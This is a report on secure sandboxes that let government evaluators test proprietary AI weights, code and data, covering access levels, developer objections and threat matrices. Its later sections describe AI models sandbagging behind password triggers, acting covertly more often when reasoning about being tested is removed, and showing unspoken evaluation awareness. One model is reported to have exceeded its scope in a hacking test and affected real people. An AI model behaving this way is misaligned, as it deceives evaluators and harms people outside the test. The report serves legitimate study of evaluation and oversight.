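# Secure sandboxes for government safety testing of proprietary AI models, code and training data

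## What a secure evaluation sandbox is and what it protects

A secure evaluation sandbox is a controlled computing environment in which an outside evaluator can run agreed tests on a developer's secret AI materials but can take out only approved results. The evaluator here is a public body that tests AI models for safety. It may want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether the model has a hidden fault that ordinary questions would miss, or what dangerous material went into its training. Typing prompts into the finished product can answer only some of these questions. Answering the rest requires access to things that the developer guards as trade secrets and, increasingly, as matters of national security.

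Evaluators currently usually use a simpler setup, sending prompts through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

### Weights, code and data

A large AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Inference code loads the weights and uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has both has a working copy of the model. They can run it on their own machines without the developer's content filters, logs or usage limits, and the developer cannot take the copy back. They can also retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which retraining a language model on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of its built-in safety measures.

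Even without the weights needed to run the model, inference code reveals design choices that a competitor could copy, including the number, size and type of the model's layers and the procedure for choosing each word of output. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms, including better architecture, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

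Training code is the software that produced the weights, together with settings that engineers may have spent weeks or months tuning. Training data is the material the model learned from, such as text, images, and the judgments of people paid to rate its answers. A rival with the code, the data and enough chips could train a similar model from scratch. The data can also contain personal information or illegal material, which anyone with a copy could search for.

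A thief can work out a model's weights without copying the file that holds them, by using activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model's weights. A sandbox therefore has to control the results that leave it as well as the files inside it.

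### Degrees of access

Evaluators describe their level of access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they see only the model's outputs. For example, an evaluator might ask the model 500 questions about computer hacking and score the replies.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, commonly the probability it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can then read the probability of each answer to a multiple-choice question directly, instead of asking the question many times and counting the answers. These probabilities can also reveal the width of the model's layers, which many developers keep secret.

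White-box access lets a tester see and change everything in a model, including its weights, its activations, and the gradients that show how a small change in the model or its input would alter the output. Casper and colleagues illustrate its value with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box tester can pose as a liberal and then as a conservative and compare the answers, but matching answers show only that the model did not pander on the prompts tried. A white-box tester can check whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If it cannot, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander on politics, though methods for reading internals remain imperfect.

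Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Their most useful category for designing a sandbox is "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the weights indirectly but cannot copy them. In their comparison of methods, this arrangement permits every model test that full white-box access permits, from gradient-based attacks to retraining. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

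These labels are not standardised. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it at the de facto white-box level or above. A reader who knows only that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore cannot tell whether the evaluator could retrain the model.

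### Two sets of secrets

Sharing a test with the developer carries risks, just as sharing a model with the evaluator does. If the developer obtains the test questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's scores will no longer reliably measure its abilities. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain hazardous information.

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let Pₘ be the information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information the evaluator needs from the owner. Let Pₑ be the information the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and Rₘ the information the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if Pₘ and Rₑ overlap, because the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if Pₑ and Rₘ also overlap.

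The overlap between Pₘ and Rₑ includes weights, activations, architecture and training data. The other overlap includes the test questions, even though a developer has no obvious need to read them. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling secrets carefully, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which exposes the questions.

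Testing through a developer's API has this weakness because every prompt passes through the developer's servers. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Knowing the test method can compromise an evaluation as much as knowing the questions. In the emissions scandal of 2015, Volkswagen had sold cars with software that recognised the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls on the road. Bucknall and colleagues observe that an AI developer would not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when testing is happening and keeps control of the system. It could supply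 one version of the model for testing and sell another. They do not accuse any developer of doing this, but they point out that an evaluator working through an API could not tell.

Keeping the test secret from the developer can limit what evaluators find. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access and better information, though they would have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. Government evaluators tend to be short of the staff and time this takes.

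### Keeping secrets in and keeping the model in

In this report, a secure sandbox restrains people who might copy secrets. In computing, "sandbox" often means an enclosure that stops a program from affecting the machines around it. AI testers need that kind of enclosure too, and this report uses "containment" for measures that stop the tested model from acting outside the test environment.

A sandbox can contain a model but fail to protect its weights from theft, or the reverse. A model on an isolated computer cannot attack other systems, but an evaluator may still copy its weights to a portable drive. Strong encryption can make the weights unreadable to everyone in the building, but a running model that is given an internet connection for a test could still break into someone else's server. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the UK House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science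 and Trade Committee, records that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

A government sandbox needs both protections, and the most sensitive tests are the hardest to contain. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, evaluators prefer to use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. To measure hacking skill, they may also give it tools and targets. A model that escaped from such a test could take the developer's secrets with it.

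### The government evaluators

The US evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Most of the literature uses the name it had until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In the same article, former officials say its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNN put its staff at roughly 30.

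CAISI tests models by agreement with developers. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). No statute sets out this role, a weakness that Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses. An executive order of June 2026 added a separate, classified assessment of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they first release a model to selected partners. Participation is also voluntary, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains.

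The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has about three times the staff of its US counterpart and a much larger budget. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of such a power among the gaps in British regulation. In October 2026, however, the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

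The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis because it works under a statute, the AI Act. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate models and to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, is a research body, not a regulator.

### From structured transparency to secure evaluation

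The idea behind the sandbox is older than the current concern with AI models. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) covers sensitive information of every kind, from medical records to state secrets. It defines "structured transparency" as any arrangement that enforces rules set in advance about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about the contents.

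Three problems make it hard to share information for a single purpose. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually reuse it at will. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others, as when a customer proves their age with a driving licence that also shows their address. A trusted third party can ease both problems, but then somebody has to watch the third party, which is the recursive oversight problem. Giving a government a model's weights to answer one question about safety raises all three.

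Trask and colleagues also divided structured transparency into five components and explained each using the example of a letter sent by post. The table compares each part of their example with what that component would require in a model evaluation.

| Component | In a posted letter | In a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope hides the contents from the postal service | The evaluator's tests run on weights that the evaluator cannot read |
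| Output privacy | The writer leaves sensitive details out of the text | Nobody can work back from the released results to the weights or data |
| Input verification | A signature identifies the sender | The evaluator can confirm that this is the model the developer sells |
| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the letter | Both sides can confirm that the agreed test produced the result |
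| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the rules alone |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) groups its technical safeguards for testing general-purpose AI models under the same five headings. Trask and colleagues thought the copy problem could never truly be solved, but that technical tools combined with legal and social measures could make it less harmful.

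By 2024 the argument had narrowed to AI audits. In March the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that thorough evaluation would sometimes require access to documentation, data, code and models, and that government should help to arrange it. Casper and colleagues made the technical case for such access. A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box auditor can show that a fault exists but not that none does, and often cannot trace a fault to its cause.

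*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the strengths of black-box testing, which is easy to repeat, shows how the system behaves in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions differ less than this emphasis suggests, because the 2024 paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

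In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers, developers and government institutes to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It stated that an academic consensus had solidified that deeper access allows greater scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make this access possible. Casper was a lead writer of the report and also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the agreement between the two partly reflects shared authorship in a small field.

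The same report found that the secure infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion, with US and UK government testing among the few deeper examples. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The Singapore contributors left two tasks open: working out which level of access suits which evaluation, and doing the engineering needed to provide it efficiently.

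## Why developers resist sharing weights, code and training data

Developers guard weights, code and training data for different reasons. Someone who steals the weights can run the model immediately, while stolen code or data would help a rival build a similar one. The data might also show that the developer had broken a contract or the law. When the evaluator is a government, developers also worry about how officials will use what they learn and which country those officials serve.

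### Weights: copying, misuse and theft by states

Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, so a competitor who obtains them gets the product of the developer's research and computing budget without paying for either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names competitors and state-sponsored groups as the main threats here. The report is from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

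A thief can also retrain the model for harmful work. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals launched in 2023, was built on GPT-J 6B, a small model whose weights anyone could download. Its maker claimed to have trained it further on data about malicious software, and criminals could use it for phishing and for writing malware. Someone who stole the weights of a leading model could retrain a far more capable model in the same way.

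If a model's weights were stolen, its developer would also be unable to see how the thief used them. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate cyberattacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic could investigate because the model ran on its own service, where it had records of the activity. It would have no records from a stolen copy running on a foreign intelligence agency's computers.

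Keeping outsiders away from the weights does not prevent every kind of copying. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to distil OpenAI's models, or train a new model on their outputs. Hurel and colleagues point out that this alleged abuse was of OpenAI's ordinary API and did not involve a break-in. A developer that sells public access already runs this risk, and a few evaluators add little to it.

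### Code: methods a rival could reuse

Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. These methods include how the developer prepares the data, trains the model and teaches it to behave safely.

Preventing people from copying files protects training code less well than it protects weights. Nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but an engineer who reads the code can remember which sequence of training stages worked and which failed. Knowing about the failures is also valuable, because it helps a rival avoid repeating them. The developer may later find it hard to prove that a competitor's improvement came from the code rather than from the competitor's own research.

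### Training data: the recipe, other people's information and lawsuits

Even without the data, a list of sources can reveal where the developer looked for good material, and the processing records show what the developer threw away and how it mixed the rest. In July 2025 *Business Insider* reported that a contractor had left a folder open to the public, with guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues found no report that anyone had used the contents maliciously. The leak came from the developer's own supply chain, which already involves many outsiders.

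Some training data belongs to other people or describes them. Text collected from the web contains names, addresses and private remarks, and privacy law may restrict who the developer can share them with. A publisher that licenses its archive for training may have made the developer agree not to share it. In that case the developer would need the publisher's consent, or a law that overrides the contract, before giving an evaluator access to the archive.

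Copyright gives developers a reason for secrecy that has little to do with competition. The best evidence that a company copied a book is usually its training data and the records of where that data came from. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion that September. Its liability depended on how it had acquired the books, which nobody could have established just by prompting the model.

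Secrecy does not fully protect a developer, because courts can order it to let its opponents inspect its training data once a lawsuit reaches that stage. Without such an order, a government evaluator searching the data for something else, such as instructions for making weapons, might still find pirated material, and its notes could become evidence.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix, which RUSI published in May 2026, is the most systematic attempt to rate these dangers. Hurel and colleagues developed it from three online workshops held between October and December 2025. They drew on 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers, testing organisations, government and civil society. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

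Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and it has an interest in how dangerous outside access appears. The ratings cover only private evaluation companies and independent researchers. Hurel and colleagues excluded government regulators and law enforcement, so the matrix leaves out dangers that arise from a government's powers and other interests.

The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means the access is a primary means of causing the harm, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm meaningfully easier but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings do not estimate how often a harm will occur or how much it would cost.

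The table gives the ratings for the three kinds of access developers resist most, with ordinary querying for comparison. A dash marks a combination the matrix treats as not applicable.

| Risk | What happens | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals | Seeing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | High |
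| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model's behaviour | – | – | High | Medium |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals secrets by mistake | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | An intruder uses stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
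| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period | Medium | – | High | – |

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation as a possible result of the other seven risks. They conclude that changing a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, because an altered model can affect everyone who uses it afterwards. This danger is serious if the evaluator edits the copy that the developer sells, but much smaller if the evaluator works on a duplicate that the developer deletes after the test.

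Querying is also rated "high" risk, for safety bypass, yet developers sell query access to millions of people. They accept the risk because the revenue outweighs it and because they can monitor for abuse. A high rating is therefore a reason to add protection, but does not by itself justify refusing access.

The matrix has no separate row for training code, and its training-data row covers training methods as well as the data. Hurel and colleagues say elsewhere in the report that training data can support model theft, but they mark that combination as not applicable in the matrix. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that developers disclose few incidents.

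### The LLaMA leak and the Google trade-secret case

In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta did not intend the release, but someone with a copy had to upload the model.

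Hurel and colleagues illustrate their categories with real incidents, and this leak is the only one in which a developer had given outsiders access for research. It justifies the fear that approved researchers may fail to protect a model. But Meta had sent the researchers the files, so it depended on every recipient to keep them safe. The leak is a strong argument against handing over weights, but a much weaker one against letting researchers test weights that stay under the developer's control.

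Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, and that some contained chip designs. Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

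In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. By October Ding was appealing and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

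The case supports the fear that someone will take a developer's methods to a rival, but it is weaker evidence of theft by states, since the espionage convictions were overturned. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for almost a year. A developer could fairly argue that each evaluator it admits is one more person who might do the same. But an evaluator in a sandbox would be watched much more closely than Ding was, and could not simply upload files to a personal account.

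### What developers fear from governments

A government that tested many companies' models would be an attractive target for spies. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. If it had held the weights of all 30, a single break-in could have exposed models from several competing companies.

Government testers also make mistakes. In one of the UK institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the agreed scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. Containment failed, but the model's weights did not leak. A developer might still hesitate to trust the institute with its secrets.

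Developers have reason to worry about how officials will use the results. If an evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards, or learns which computer systems the model can break into, an intelligence agency could use that knowledge. In the United States, safety testing and intelligence work are closely connected, since the director of the National Security Agency decides which models undergo the classified cyber assessment. Governments also buy AI, and officials who know a supplier's weaknesses could use them in a price negotiation or mention them to colleagues who are choosing between suppliers. Because a government that tests models also gathers intelligence and buys AI, developers can take these risks seriously even if nobody has abused an evaluation.

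A government can also use what it knows against a developer. In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, citing a risk that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although it suggested that the flaw was narrow. According to headlines carried with ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company then tightened its safeguards and offered the government wider early access to end the dispute. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer watching these events might well decide to tell the government as little as possible.

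### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

The developer's home government may also object to testing by foreign evaluators. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to a limited group of approved partners. The *Financial Times* then reported that the UK institute had not received the model for testing before its release, although comparable US organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time that a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. UK officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

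Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time. Some coverage linked it to the institute's findings about Mythos 5, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not done so. In its launch announcement, the company said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad.

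A likely explanation is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them, as *Politico* reported on 24 September. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to *Bloomberg*, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

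*Politico* wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but Anthropic declined to comment. The White House's request was probably the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, though this is unconfirmed. The UK government had also said that its institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. This is consistent with the stated policy only if US officials had tested Astra first.

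The US government dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give the institute early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that testing would continue. Asked by a reporter whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). In December the institute published findings from its pre-deployment testing (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

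The White House official argued that US agencies wanted to learn what the model could do, and repair their own systems, before anyone else found out. Better protection for Anthropic's weights would not have met that concern, because British officials would have learned what the model could do even from a perfectly secure test.

### How secrecy protects developers from scrutiny

Secrecy protects a developer from scrutiny as well as theft. It makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's safety claims, find out where its data came from or discover that its own tests missed something. Hurel and colleagues note that commercial pressure and the speed of development can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. They also cite other researchers' warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

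Developers' policies on outside access vary more than the risks seem to justify. Hurel and colleagues cite research which found that some major companies were open while others gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. These companies protect similar assets from similar thieves, so security alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although some may have better defences or more to lose.

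The security fears may still be real. The same refusal can both protect a trade secret and hide an embarrassing fact, and an outsider usually cannot tell which matters more to the company. Offering a secure sandbox is one way to find out. A developer that mainly fears theft should become more willing to cooperate as the protection improves, while one that mainly fears what testers might find will still have a reason to refuse.

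### Which objections a sandbox can answer

A sandbox is best at preventing people from copying weights. A large model's weights take up an enormous file, while the approved results of a test may fit on a few pages, so strict limits on what leaves the sandbox can stop anyone from taking a complete copy. The LLaMA leak could not have happened in the same way if the researchers had never received the files. A sandbox can also cut off an evaluator's access on an agreed date and destroy any altered copies of the model. Most of the technical controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as hardware enclaves and logins that expire, address these kinds of dangers.

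Methods are harder to protect. Software inside the sandbox could check training code for particular features and report only the results, so that no evaluator has to read the code. To answer some questions, an evaluator will still have to read it and will remember part of it. The developer then depends on confidentiality agreements and restrictions on where the evaluator may work next.

The same approach can reduce the exposure of personal and licensed data, because a program can search the files and return a count without displaying them. But it does not ease developers' fear of copyright suits, because the count itself could reveal that the data contains thousands of pirated books. A law could bar the government from sharing that finding, but officials would then have to keep quiet about possible lawbreaking.

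Developers' objections to sharing with governments are mostly about how legitimate results would be used. A sandbox can limit officials to the answers they agreed to seek, which keeps them from browsing for commercial information. But some answers that a safety evaluator needs, such as "this model can break into that kind of network", would also interest an intelligence agency. Only rules that bind the government can control what it then does with them. Even a good sandbox doesn't help if the developer's home government forbids a foreign test, as the White House briefly did.

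## Deciding what access each safety question needs

An evaluator will usually do better to request only the access that a particular safety question requires, because asking for a developer's weights, code and training data together raises the objections to sharing each of them at once. The evaluator can write down the safety claim it wants to check, choose a test that could prove the claim false, and request the least access that the test needs.

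The claim has to be specific enough for a test to refute, such as "this model does not help an untrained person make a nerve agent, even with its content filters off". "This model is safe" is too broad for any test to refute. The claim should also state what users will be able to do to the model, because if they can alter it, a test of the unaltered model covers only part of what they could do with it. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can do the same. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable to evaluators of models that users can fine-tune.

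The access evaluators need depends largely on the test they choose. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, sets of test questions and hand-written attacks require only the ability to query the model. Attacks that use gradients to search for a harmful prompt require access to those gradients, and techniques for interpreting a model require its activations or weights. Checking the training data requires access to the data itself, which even full access to the finished model does not include.

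### The access levels AL1 to AL3

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three standard levels of access, partly to clarify what "appropriate" means in the EU's code of practice. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
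|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Querying it before release, including helpful-only versions, with filters on or off; reading its written reasoning | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; probabilities of possible next words; filter scores | Seeing and changing activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
| Information about the model | Topics included in and excluded from training; standing instructions and tools; safeguards and how well they work; brief statements about in-house results | Settings used to run the model; detailed in-house test methods | Detailed breakdown of the training data and its preparation; full in-house test reports; filter thresholds |
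| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Large jumps in ability where the release decision depends on the results |

Information about a model can settle a question that more queries would not. For example, if a model refuses to answer a question about explosives, an evaluator who has read the developer's standing instructions to the model can check whether the instructions forbid the topic or the model does not know the answer.

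Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer AL2 safely. They found no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The levels are more useful for describing an access arrangement than for requesting one. An evaluator investigating the training data may need more data access than AL3 provides but no more model access than AL1 provides. Charnock and colleagues recognise this and suggest treating their categories as a menu. The next table applies this approach to five questions.

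| Safety question | Test that could refute a reassuring answer | Least access needed | What black-box testing would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model help with a dangerous task? | Set the task for a helpful-only version with filters off | Querying (AL1) | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning |
| Is it hiding a capability? | Fine-tune it on a few correct answers and test it again | Fine-tuning (AL2) | A convincing imitation of a weaker model |
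| Does it behave differently when it suspects a test? | Remove the signs of suspicion and compare its behaviour | Editing its reasoning, or changing its activations (AL3) | Suspicion that the model does not put into words |
| Did the developer really remove hazardous knowledge? | Fine-tune it on related material and see how quickly the knowledge returns | Fine-tuning (AL2) | Knowledge that ordinary prompts no longer reach |
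| Did someone tamper with the training data? | Search the data for planted examples | Searching the full dataset | Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances |

### Does the model help with a dangerous task?

Answering this question requires only the model's outputs, but an ordinary customer account is not enough. The evaluator needs a helpful-only version with the filters off, and higher usage limits to collect enough results to draw a conclusion. It should also see the model's written reasoning, which helps to distinguish a model that cannot do the task from one that refuses to.

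A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than a success, because a better prompt might have worked. More time helps, since evaluators can build tools for the model and repeat failed attempts. AL2 access to word probabilities also helps.

Sometimes the developer concedes that the model has the ability but claims that its filters will stop misuse. The evaluator then needs to attack the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the US and UK government institutes several versions of their filters for this purpose, along with details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses.

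### Is the model hiding a capability?

A model "sandbags" when it performs worse on a test than it could. This might happen because of a flaw in its training, because the model is pursuing some aim of its own, or because a dishonest developer trained it to fool the evaluator.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. One team prepared five models. Two would underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team had to find the sandbagging models.

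In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. After 160 hours of work, they had judged only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

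In the second phase, the testers could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training on just one restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, and the testers caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier. But training also improved some of the honest models, which made them look like they had been sandbagging. Two of the testers' five final judgments were correct.

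Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a government evaluator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it can fine-tune the model and measure the result without deciding whether the model sandbagged on the earlier test.

Fine-tuning reliably restored performance only when the training examples came from the same test. An evaluator investigating weapons would therefore have to bring correct answers about weapons into the sandbox, and may need human experts to write them for the most capable models. Taylor and colleagues also warn that performance may be easier to restore in models with a password than in models that sandbag on their own.

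### Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test?

Test awareness, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters most for claims about how a model behaves, such as "this model does not deceive its users", because the model might behave well only when it suspects a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects the evidence. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, wrote the article with AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI developers.

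In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often the model then acted covertly. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

The two starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers could remove this reasoning only from episodes that contained it and insert it only into episodes that did not. If so, o3 acted covertly about 24% of the time when its reasoning, edited or not, did not mention a test. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is good evidence that suspicion of a test caused the better behaviour. Evaluators could not have run this experiment through an ordinary API, which does not let them rewrite a model's reasoning.

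A model may also register that it is being tested without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, and described the work in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, and Anthropic discarded transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. It then used an "activation verbalizer", a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verbalizer is trained alongside a second model, which tries to rebuild the original activations from the description alone.

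Anthropic applied the verbalizer just before Mythos Preview began each reply and searched the resulting descriptions for phrases such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Apollo reports that this found unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. Another 9.4% of the model's turns, more than those two groups combined, were too ambiguous to classify.

Apollo credits these findings partly to a probe, a simple formula for detecting a chosen pattern in activations. But the system card's classification of turns relied on the verbalizer. Anthropic built the probe by comparing activations on prompts that described the same situation with and without calling it a test, and found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer.

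As a check, Anthropic examined 465 coding sessions from real use inside the company. The verbalizer found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%), so it was not reporting test awareness indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that the verbalizer might raise more false alarms in real work with higher stakes.

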